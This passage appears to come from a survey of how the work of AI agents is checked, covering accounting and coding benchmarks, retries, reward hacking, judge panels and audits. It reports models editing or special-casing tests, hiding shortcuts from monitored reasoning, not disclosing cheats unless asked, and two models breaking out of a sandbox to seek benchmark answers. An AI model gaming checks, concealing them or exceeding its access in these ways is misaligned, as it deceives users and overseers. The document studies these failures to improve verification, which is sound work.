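In FinBalance, the model has to write the ledger itself, whereas a bank reconciliation starts with a finished one. Each of the 710 records is a bundle of invoices, contracts, bank statements and other documents from an invented company, including some irrelevant ones. The model writes the ledger entries, cites the documents behind each one and reports a final balance sheet, which lists what the company owns and owes. In 230 of the records, Tumpati and colleagues planted a contradiction, such as an untaxed invoice that relies on an expired exemption certificate. For these, the model should name the type of contradiction and leave the balance sheet empty.

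For the other 480 records, software also calculated the balance sheet that followed from the model's own entries.

| Model | Reported balance sheet right | Balance sheet from its entries right | Entries written, relative to the number expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
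| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

DeepSeek Chat's entries added up to the correct balance sheet seven times as often as the model reported a correct one. It recorded the transactions well enough but failed to add them up, and comparing the entries with the reported balance sheet shows this. The comparison is much less useful for Grok-4.3, which wrote only 40% of the expected number of entries. If a model overlooks an invoice, the invoice is missing from both the entries and the balance sheet, so the two still agree.

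On a smaller set of 143 records, the harness gave models this comparison as feedback, and each model had one chance to revise. The feedback might show, for example, that a model had reported current assets of $48,500 while its entries implied $51,300. In three model families, the share of balance sheets that were exactly right rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. The harness never supplied the correct answer, but its feedback included the totals implied by the entries, so a model with the right entries only had to copy them. In 45 cases, Gemini 3 Flash had written the right entries but the wrong balance sheet. One revision fixed 38 of them, while picking the most consistent of three fresh attempts fixed 13.

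The same feedback made models worse at noticing contradictory documents. The share of planted contradictions they correctly identified fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller set has only 23 such records, so these are net losses of 3, 4 and 12 records. Gemini's drop is not statistically significant, but Haiku's is too large to attribute to chance. A second round of feedback added about 3 points to Gemini's gain in correct balance sheets, but Gemini correctly identified two fewer contradictions than after the first round.

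Tumpati and colleagues attribute the loss to what the feedback left out. If a model missed the contradiction at first, the harness responded with the differences between totals, and the model then tried to make the totals agree even though the documents could not. It might help to have the model look for contradictions before it sees any totals.

On the smaller set, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. An entry counts as wrong unless it cites exactly the expected set of documents, so one that cites the right invoice but leaves out the exchange-rate notice fails. The 52% is therefore not a rate of unsupported entries in the sense used for citations earlier. Telling the model more firmly to cite its evidence lowered the rate by only 1.4 points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26 points.

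### Closing the books

In a real company, each month's books also start from the previous month's closing balances. The research company Penrose tested this in 2025 with AccountingBench, which gave models a year of records from a real software business. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but later were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars. An extra 1% error every month would compound to only about 13% over a year, so the models probably did worse as the books got messier. They sometimes recorded transactions before working out what the data meant, and then struggled to correct the resulting errors.

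Penrose also described models that used unrelated transactions to close a gap. This is harder to spot than an invented balancing entry, because a reviewer who looks for the transaction behind the amount will find one. It is also a simple form of reward hacking, which the next section covers.

The models in that test are now more than a year old. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reported results for nine newer models in July. The benchmark has 160 tasks, 61 of them reconciliations, at ten invented companies, each frozen at the end of a month. Accountants wrote an average of 14 pass-or-fail criteria per task. Claude Fable 5 did best on reconciliation, meeting 59% of the criteria.

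Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that at least one model earned some credit on more than 95% of the tasks, but no model got more than 2.6% of tasks completely right in all eight attempts. On 58% of tasks, no model got everything right in any attempt. These tasks are harder than ordinary bookkeeping because the developers selected for material on which three leading models scored badly. The results also don't show whether errors still compound over a year, because every task starts from books prepared by the benchmark's designers.

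A reconciliation can succeed and still miss an error, as one published task shows. A law firm records certain costs it pays for clients as advances, which are an asset. The agent, built on Muse Spark 1.1, had to compare the firm's list of advances with the matching general ledger account and check that costs were in the right accounts. Both the list and the account came to zero, and the agent reported that they agreed and that the ledger needed no correction. But $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees that belonged among the advances had been recorded in an expense account, so the fees were missing from both records the agent compared.

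The agent found the bills but never opened the document that determined how the firm should treat them. Benchek and colleagues class this mainly as a failure to gather information and add that the agent wrongly took the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing. In other runs, the models reached the right intermediate result but later dropped or contradicted it, like the agents that ignored their own totals in the Treasury tables.

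Fixed rules miss the same errors as totals unless someone writes a rule for the category itself. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, planted errors in the books of 30 simulated Brazilian companies, then recalculated the later records so that the books mostly stayed consistent. Each company had one mechanical error, such as a duplicate or unbalanced entry, and one error of judgement, such as personal spending recorded as a company expense. A program with fixed rules found 28 of the 30 mechanical errors and raised 11 false alarms. It found none of the errors of judgement because it had no rules for them. Theodoro and Theodoro point out that someone could write such rules, but a rule for personal spending would have to test what the money bought as well as whether the accounts balance.

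### From a report to its result files

An agent that runs experiments and writes a paper also leaves two records of the same facts, the paper and the files with the results. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reconciled these records for papers from a benchmark in which nine agents worked on open scientific problems. They checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, and the other 211 were reported results. The files supported 158 of the 211.

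That left 53 unsupported numbers. Most were not made up, since 47 of the 53 were in the agents' files as the result of something else. Adjusting for the way the researchers drew the sample lowers this share from 89% to 81%. One paper gave a standard deviation as if it were an error rate, and others credited the proposed method with a result from the baseline it was supposed to beat. Another reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken. The remaining six numbers had no plausible source in the files, though the agents may have calculated some of them without saving the result.

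Automatically searching the files for the number is therefore close to useless, because a match doesn't show that both numbers measure the same thing. With thousands of results on file, a wrong number usually matches something. When the researchers tried values that were wrong by construction, 88% of them matched an entry.

Their own checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the label of each matching result. If $C$ is the set of words around the number and $E$ is the set of words in the result's label and file name, the score is

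$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

Suppose the paper supplies nine words and the label four. With three words in common, the score is 0.32, and with one it is 0.10. The checker requires at least 0.12. It then tries ten slightly different values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 for 0.8749, and accepts the number only if the real value scores higher than all of them. This helps prevent false matches in a file full of similar numbers with similar labels, where almost any value would have a plausible match.

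The researchers also gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the same passages and candidate results that the human reviewers saw.

| Check | Supported numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) | Pass reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number appears in the files | 158 | 50 | 76% |
| The number and its context match | 78 | 7 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 judges the evidence | about 150 | 19 | 89% |

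About 75% of the numbers in this sample were supported, so finding a number in the files made it only one percentage point more likely to be supported. The context checker did much better but rejected half of the supported numbers, and the adjusted figures suggest it would reject about 65% of them in an ordinary batch. The language model rejected few supported numbers but accepted nearly three times as many unsupported ones as the context checker. On a subset the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that passed both checks were supported.

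A number that fails the context check is therefore a difference that still needs an explanation, like the uncashed cheque. People could trace an estimated 57% of the numbers that the checker didn't accept in one sample, and 72% in another. Many were in sentences with so many figures that the surrounding words matched several results poorly.

The human labels are fairly reliable. The two reviewers agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled, although both were members of the research team. The split between misplaced and missing numbers could differ in other fields, since all the papers come from one benchmark in the computational and physical sciences.

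The result files are also less independent than a bank statement. The agent wrote the code that produced them, so a faulty experiment puts the same wrong number in both the files and the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that software insert results into the paper directly from the files, which would prevent most copying mistakes. An agent could still point the software at the wrong run, and the number would then match its source file exactly.

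## What happens when agents retry and train against a check

The error rates in the previous sections describe how often a check is wrong on a given batch of work. But agents retry, developers pick the best of several attempts, and training rewards whatever passes. This changes the work that passes, so a pass can become weaker evidence of success even if the check stays the same.

### Retrying until something passes

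Suppose an agent attempts a task again and again, starting afresh each time, until the check accepts an attempt. Each attempt is right with probability $p$. The check passes right work with probability $s$ and wrong work with probability $f$. An attempt therefore ends in a correct pass with probability $ps$ and in a false pass with probability $(1-p)f$. Otherwise the agent tries again. Every run eventually stops at one of the two kinds of pass, so the pass reliability is

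$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, this is 90% if the agent gets half its attempts right, but only 32% if it gets one in twenty right.

The formula is Bayes' rule from the first section with different letters, so for a single task a pass on the tenth attempt is as reliable as one on the first. Across a batch of tasks, however, retries can lower the share of passes that are right. Suppose the agent gets 100 tasks, half with $p = 0.5$ and half with $p = 0.05$. With one attempt each, about 32 tasks pass, and 77% of those are right. With unlimited retries, all 100 pass, and 61% are right. Retries add about 36 correct results and 32 wrong ones, because the hard tasks that used to fail now pass too.

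The number of attempts is therefore useful evidence, which a person who sees only the final pass doesn't have. In this batch, a pass on the first attempt is 77% reliable, a pass on the fourth 56%, and a pass on the sixth 43%.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that earlier failures don't change the chance that the next attempt is right ($p$) or the chance that it passes if it is wrong ($f$). An agent that reads an error message may find its mistake, which raises $p$, or learn what the check tests, which raises $f$.

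Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, worked out the limits of retrying against a check and measured them on short programming exercises. They had each model write 50 solutions per exercise for one set of exercises and at least 200 for the other. They checked the solutions with the exercises' original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to find false passes. Weaker models produced more false passes. If a strong model's accuracy on one attempt is higher than the share of a weak model's passing solutions that are correct, the weak model can't catch up, even with unlimited free attempts. False passes also became more common as the number of attempts grew, because the models solved the easy exercises within a few tries and only the hard ones were left.

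They then scored a right solution as $1$ and a false pass as $-c$. Accepting a pass is worthwhile only if the chance that it is right exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 80% when $c = 4$. At that value, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown. In the invented batch above, the agent should give up after four attempts even with $c = 1$.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. A checker that never passes wrong work ($f = 0$), such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, imposes no such ceiling, and the only downside of retrying is the time it takes.

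### Picking the best of many attempts

A developer can also run many attempts separately and keep the one with the highest score. The agent doesn't learn from the check this way, but the choice favours attempts whose scores are too high. Suppose true quality and measurement error each have a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten scores will be about 2.2 points above average, but the attempt that earned it will be only about 1.1 points better than average, half the improvement the score suggests.

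Scoring the winner again would remove the half that came from luck, but a cheat would probably earn the same high score a second time. If 1% of attempts get a perfect score by cheating and honest attempts never reach one, the best of 100 attempts is a cheat 63% of the time.

### Training on the score

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's attempts. On a coding task, it might run the tests and give one point for a pass and none for a failure. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) links this kind of training to better reasoning and to agents that can carry out long sequences of tool calls.

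The score is the same for a right solution and for a wrong one that passes. A model that satisfies the measure without doing the work is reward hacking. It could, for example, write a billing script that recognises the customer in the test and returns the expected amount. (A balancing entry does much the same for a ledger.)

A simple form of training keeps the attempts that passed and teaches the model to imitate them. Suppose on some hard tasks honest attempts pass 10% of the time, a shortcut passes 90% of the time, and the model takes the shortcut in 1% of its attempts. The odds of a shortcut are nine times as high among the attempts that pass as among all attempts. If the model copies the passing mixture exactly in each round, its use of the shortcut rises from 1% to 8%, 45% and 88% over three rounds. On easy tasks, where honest attempts also pass 90% of the time, shortcut use stays at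 1%. Real training is more gradual and also improves the honest attempts, so this example exaggerates how fast the shortcut spreads.

Retrying from scratch doesn't change $f$, but this kind of training raises it. If the agent that gets half its attempts right now cheats in 40% of the others and always passes the check when it does, $f$ rises from 10% to 46%. Pass reliability then falls from 90% to 66%, even though the check and the number of right attempts stay the same.

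*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) fits this account. It gave coding models hard, unfamiliar problems in an environment designed not to leak the answers. Nearly every model looked for an existing answer anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. The paper interprets this as a habit the models acquired in training environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, but the experiment observed the models only after training. The models may instead have picked up the habit from human programmers, who also look for existing fixes.

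Agents can search for answers well beyond the task's own files. Nolan reports that during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, two OpenAI models broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the benchmark.

### Tests that honest work can't pass

It is usually hard to tell from a pass whether the agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making tests contradict the task's written description. One version of each task changes a single expected value, and another adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so $s$ is zero and any pass is a violation. For the software repairs, the researchers also confirmed that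 neither the original human fix nor an empty change would pass.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the repairs with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short programming exercises with one changed value, it passed 2.9%. The cheats were of four types:

- editing the tests;
- writing code that recognises a test and treats it as a special case;
- making comparisons succeed whatever the values;
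- giving different answers to repeated identical calls.

On the contradictory repairs, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used all four types.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran the short exercises on newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 exercises (43%) that had one changed value. Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. No model passed an exercise with contradictory tests. Retrying doesn't seem to have caused the cheating. In 16 of the 55 cheats Ghosh examined, the agent wrote the special case before running any test, and a streak of failed tests predicted cheating no better than chance.

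However, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs on impossible coding tasks, and reported the contradiction in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of its 120 runs. Chance doesn't explain the difference between the two results for Sonnet. The tasks and the surrounding instructions differed, so neither figure is the model's general cheating rate.

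Phan and colleagues question whether these passes should be called cheating, because an agent faced with an obviously broken test may reasonably try to repair it, and may say so. Ghosh's results partly support them. When asked for a final report, the models disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats. But Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cheats when they weren't asked, so a user who saw only the passing tests would be misled.

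### Planted opportunities

*CheatBench* avoids broken tests. Its tasks look possible, the context makes clear that the agent should do its own work, and the environment contains a clue that leads to a forbidden aid. For example, an agent might have to work out where a photograph was taken when another file contains the coordinates. Trying to use that file counts as cheating even if the attempt fails, but merely noticing the clue does not.

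| Agent | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Software engineering | Average of ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 82% | 45% | 50% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 100% | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 55% | 0% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 94% | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 100% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 40% | 5% | 75% |
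| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 55% | 15% | 78% |

These figures measure how often agents take an opportunity that someone has planted for them, which is probably much more often than they cheat in ordinary work. One of the ten categories measures how far the agent shifts its forecasts towards the user's opinion, so the average isn't purely a cheating rate. The variation across each row is more informative. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix in the software tasks, but it took the competitor's material in every knowledge-work task.

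Stated intentions are also a poor guide to what an agent will do. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next call. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the shortcut in none of 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 86% of the impossible coding tasks.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to find out whether the model is cheating. Penalising the model whenever that reasoning mentions a shortcut can teach it to take shortcuts without mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that when Google did this by accident, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

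Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't feed into any released model. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted the hacking terms would have reported a large improvement even though the problem had got worse.

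In a comparable run where the scoring didn't include the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often throughout. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from one pair of runs. A hack earns its reward whether or not the reasoning mentions it, so the model can avoid the penalty by dropping the mention, without losing the reward.

Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep the reasoning honest. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes toy experiments in which a model was penalised only for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output, and the mention disappeared from its reasoning as well.

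### Remedies

Hiding the tests is, in theory, the most effective remedy. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, it cut successful cheating to nearly zero. It also lowered the agents' scores on ordinary tasks, since an agent that can't see a test can't learn from it and may fail over a detail that only the test specifies (see the section on test suites). Hiding the tests also works only if agents can't find them, and in *Coding or Cheating?*, agents sometimes searched for them.

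Making the tests read-only stops agents from editing them and restores most of the honest performance. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it would have done little against some newer models. All 55 cheats in Ghosh's study were special cases in the solution. In all 103 of its cheats, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the solution without editing the test file.

Clear instructions and permission to stop are cheaper, and the effects can be very large:

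| Change | Agent and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5, short exercises | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5, software repairs | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| "This session is recorded." | Sonnet 5.5, short exercises | 37% | 10% | Ghosh |
| A sentence forbidding special cases | Sonnet 5.5, short exercises | 37% | 2% | Ghosh |
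| An option to stop and call a person | GPT-5, software repairs | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |

Sonnet's success on the ordinary exercises didn't change when Ghosh added these sentences. The sentence that worked best names the exact cheat, but developers can only name cheats they have thought of. General prohibitions are less effective. Phan and colleagues found that adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for independent work often reduced cheating but didn't end it, and the request for independent work made Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat more. In *ProgramBench* (2026), agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch with internet access. Although the instructions forbade cheating, judge models flagged the three stronger models for it on 20–36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code.

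Giving an agent the option to stop offers it an alternative to failing or cheating on an impossible task. This option cut o3's cheating from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. An agent may also give up on tasks it could have solved, though Zhong and colleagues describe that loss as relatively small. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised success on ordinary repairs from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. A team that wants the three-point gain in success could offer the option to stop alongside the retries.

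The case for refreshed tests is more indirect. The extra tests used by Stroebl and colleagues exposed wrong solutions that had passed the original tests, as a fresh set is meant to do. Suppose that, after many retries on a hard task, a solution that passes has a 32% chance of being correct. If it also passes a new test with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the old test's, that chance rises to 81%. This works only once, because an agent that sees the result and tries again is retrying against the new test too. Fresh tests should also help against memorised answers. How quickly a new set stops being useful is an open question, and probably depends on how much feedback agents get from it.

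### Less cheating or better-hidden cheating

Training and better checks probably reduce the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less on *CheatBench* than any other agent, across categories as different as creative writing and board games. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never exploited the checks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9% of its runs. OpenAI also taught Codex to admit failure far more often, as described earlier. Models with such similar training should not differ this much if training on checks made reward hacking unavoidable.

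The opposing argument is that training teaches a model to avoid whatever the developer measures. Google's run is the clearest example. Phan and colleagues describe another case, where Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. They also found that older models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than newer ones on matched tasks, which is hard to reconcile with steady progress. Even Opus 5.5 took the planted proof or a similar shortcut in 62% of the mathematical research runs.

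These positions differ mainly on whether learning not to cheat in one setting generalises to settings the model's developers never tested. Opus 5.5's low cheating rates in most categories suggest that it can, but GPT-6 Sol's jump from 0% on software to 100% on knowledge work shows that it often doesn't. A developer could test this by keeping some kinds of planted opportunity out of training and measuring the cheating there. A similar fall on the trained and untrained kinds would mean that training had reduced the problem, while a fall on the trained kinds alone would mean that the cheating had moved to other kinds.

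## Combining checks into a decision to accept the work

Every check misses some errors, and training can teach an agent to exploit the gaps. A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses.

### What a second check adds

Suppose each of two checks misses 30% of wrong results, and a company accepts a job only if both pass. If the misses are independent, the two checks together miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But suppose a fifth of all errors are invisible to both, for example because both checks take a mistaken request as their standard. If each check catches 87.5% of the remaining errors, it still misses 30% overall, but together they miss

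$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^2 \approx 0.21$$

Adding more checks with the same blind spot could not bring this figure below 20%. But when two checks cover each other's gaps, as the checks on the March total and on permitted changes did in the refund example, they can catch more errors than they would if their misses were independent.

Requiring two passes also rejects more good work. If each check wrongly rejects 10% of right results, independently of the other, the pair rejects 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Here is the effect on 1,000 jobs, 700 of them right:

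| | Right jobs accepted | Wrong jobs accepted | Pass reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 630 | 90 | 88% |
| Two checks, independent misses | 567 | 27 | 95% |
| Two checks, shared blind spot | 567 | 64 | 90% |

With the shared blind spot, the second check removes 26 wrong jobs and 63 right ones.

### Shared blind spots in practice

Asking several models for a verdict is a popular way to add checks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected if the models' errors had been independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected with independent errors.

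If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2, and adding more judges could never raise it above 2.6. The figures may be worse than for agent work, since the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves.

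A check can also lose its independence if the model writing it has already seen the work. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs by five models and had the same models write tests. Tests written from the task description alone exposed about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code. Writing more tests didn't make up for this. Claude Haiku 4.5 found fewer faults with 7,789 tests written with the code in view than with 4,374 tests based only on the description. Both detection rates are low partly because the researchers selected faults that were hard to expose. Still, the comparison suggests that having the model write the tests in a fresh conversation, without the code, would be an easy improvement.

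### Four checks in MultiVerse

The benchmark in *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) simulates 35 services, such as Gmail and Stripe, and counts an attempt as successful only if it passes every check that applies. The checks use different evidence. Code performs the first of the four, and a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, performs the other three. Human reviewers audited the judge's verdicts on 200 attempts.

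| Check | What it reads | Errors it can catch | Agreement with reviewers | Wrong results passed | Right results failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code assertions | Final databases | Missing records, wrong quantities or recipients | – | – | – |
| Database difference | The agent's changes and those of a correct solution | Wrong content in messages, unrequested changes | 97.5% | 5 of 86 | 0 of 114 |
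| Final message | The closing message and a reference answer | Wrong or missing information for the user | 92% | 6 of 38 | 2 of 62 |
| Instructions | The record of the run and the database changes | Skipped look-ups, steps in the wrong order, forbidden formats | 100% | 0 of 47 | 0 of 53 |

In one task, a bakery customer adds bread rolls and croissants to an order, and only the user knows the quantities. One agent entered one of each without asking. It had followed all five of its instructions, but both database checks rejected the order because it should have been for six rolls and 24 croissants. In another task, an agent sent the right album link to the right group but then summarised its actions, which its instructions forbade. It passed both database checks but failed the other two checks.

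Replacing the judge's verdicts with the reviewers' changed the overall result for 8 of the 200 attempts. Six of about 88 successes became failures, so pass reliability was about 93%, assuming the code assertions were right. The reviewers saw each verdict before giving their own, which may have made them too likely to agree with it.

Taking the majority of three verdicts from the judge didn't improve its agreement with the reviewers. A model that misreads the evidence once will often misread it again. Comparing the two database checks was more useful. In an earlier evaluation, they disagreed on 1,559 of 19,850 attempts. A language model reviewed a sample of these disagreements and attributed about 60% to a false rejection by one check or the other. One assertion accepted an email that gave the time as "7:30" but rejected one that gave it as "19:30". Yang and colleagues then corrected the faulty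 assertions they found.

The main results cover 71,280 attempts by 12 models in five harnesses. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra in the OpenHands harness, succeeded 70.0% of the time. The average success rate was 49.2%, but agents solved only 32.9% of tasks in all three runs. On tasks with added instructions, 30.6% of failed attempts failed only the instruction check and would have counted as successes without it. On tasks that required a detail from the user, the agent never consulted the user in 29.5% of attempts, and only 4.7% of those succeeded.

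In 169 of the 248 successes, the agent guessed correctly among several options with nothing to show which one the user wanted. A lucky guess passes the same checks as a justified choice if the result is the same. The checks also covered only the simulated services and the record of the run. Before the researchers tightened the restrictions, one agent uploaded an image to a public image-sharing site to solve a task, and the attempt passed.

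### A controller the model can't overrule

Afoud and Wu put the checks inside the agent's loop. In their VReAct design, a controller written in ordinary code decides whether the work may proceed, and the model can't overrule it. The design borrows the V-model from software engineering, which pairs each stage of design with a test of matching scope:

- For a single step, the check asks whether the tool's result is what the step called for.
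- For the plan, it asks whether the intermediate results fit together.
- For the original request, it asks whether the final answer satisfies it.

At each level, fixed rules check the work first, and a judge model evaluates only work that passes them. Rejected work goes back to the level where the fault arose. Each level has a limited number of retries, and when they run out, the agent abstains and reports which level failed.

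The pilot with the endless loops described in the first section used five questions, each run twice. The versions without checks gave no correct answers in the ten capped runs, while a version with fixed rules gave correct answers in eight and abstained in the other two. The second round repeated the first exactly, so the eight correct answers represent four of the five questions.

The fixed rules produced eight of the nine corrections in the pilot. The judge caught an agent submitting a placeholder as its answer, which a new three-line rule could also have caught. Afoud and Wu therefore suggest running a judge during development and writing rules for the errors it catches repeatedly.

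Adding a planner to the version with fixed rules cut its correct answers from eight to one. The pilot had no check on whether intermediate results were consistent with each other. Such a check might have caught the James Cook error described in the first section. When the researchers added a judge for the plans, it rejected all five because they couldn't guarantee what a search would return, although no plan can guarantee that.

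The pilot doesn't show that the checks caused the improvement. The versions with checks also blocked repeated identical tool calls, which alone might have stopped the loops. The judge was the same model as the agent, and no version gave a confidently wrong answer, so the pilot couldn't test whether the design catches such answers.

### Accept, reject or unresolved

Abstaining is also useful when someone decides whether to accept finished work. If the only options are accept and reject, a check that timed out has to count as one or the other. A rule with a third result could work like this:

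1. List what the job must achieve, and assign each requirement a check that can test it. Requirements that no check covers go to a person.
2. Run the cheap checks in code. If one clearly fails, reject the work and return it to the agent with the evidence.
3. Use judge models for requirements that code can't test.
4. Accept the work if every requirement has passed. If a result is missing or the checks disagree, mark it unresolved, then wait, run a better check or ask a person.

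In the billing job, the script might pass its tests while the refund stays unresolved because its postcondition is still "unknown". A person would read the citations that the calibrated rule flagged and look for relevant tax rules that the memo left out. If many jobs are waiting, the reviewer could use a text classifier to help choose which to read first.

The first step matters because a simple check can mark a requirement as met without testing it. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the date. If code is also used to check materiality, it may pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict, even though nobody has judged whether the conflict is material.

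It is cheaper to let a passing first check end the review. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) shows that a screen costing $C_J$ saves money if

$$C_J < (1-\rho)\,C_L$$

where $C_L$ is the cost of a model's review and $\rho$ is the share of work that the screen sends on to it. With a 1-cent screen, a 10-cent review and 30% of work sent on, the average cost falls from 10 cents to 4. However, the reviewer never sees the errors that the screen misses.

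Disagreement between two checks is a useful reason to involve a person, but it can't expose errors that both make. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent reviewed 60 cases that a classifier had already scored. A rule chosen afterwards sent a case to a person if the agent contradicted a confident classifier. It selected two cases, both agent errors. But the agent had overturned six correct decisions, so the rule missed at least four errors.

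How much checking a job needs also depends on how serious a mistake would be. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that remembers a shipping address from 60 days ago. It can reasonably send printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is wrong, a check costs 1 dollar and is right 90% of the time, and handing the job to a person costs 10 dollars. To minimise the expected cost under their model, the agent should:

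- go ahead if a mistake would cost less than about 31 dollars;
- check first if it would cost between 31 and 720 dollars;
- go straight to a person if it would cost more.

Even if the check confirms the address, the address still has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, which is too risky for a very valuable item. A check is worth running only if its result could change the decision. On simulated tasks, a method based on this principle spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. Neither let a harmful action through, but the method allowed only 44% of actions to proceed, and the fixed policy only 39%.

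Human review also has limits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow when agents produce more patches, and that a person's approval doesn't show how closely they read the work.

### Random audits of accepted work

The only way to find out what all the checks miss is to examine some of the work they accepted. Suppose an auditor finds no mistakes in 100 randomly chosen accepted jobs. If a share $f$ of all accepted jobs were wrong, this would happen with probability $(1-f)^{100}$, which is about 5% when $f$ is 3%. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3%. For larger samples without a mistake, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of jobs. One mistake in the 100 jobs would raise the bound from about 3% to 4.7%.

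The 3% upper bound holds only if the sample is random and the audit is accurate. An audit of the first 100 jobs each month could miss a fault that appears only at month-end. If the auditor notices only 70% of wrong jobs, the upper bound rises to about 4.2%.

The MultiVerse audit is an example of the second problem. Reviewers who had seen the judge's verdicts found no errors in 100 instruction checks. A separate review of 180 verdicts on individual instructions began with an assessment made without access to the judge's answers. In that review, 11 of the 90 recorded failures turned out to be passes. The two samples aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that auditors should reach their own verdict before seeing the judge's.

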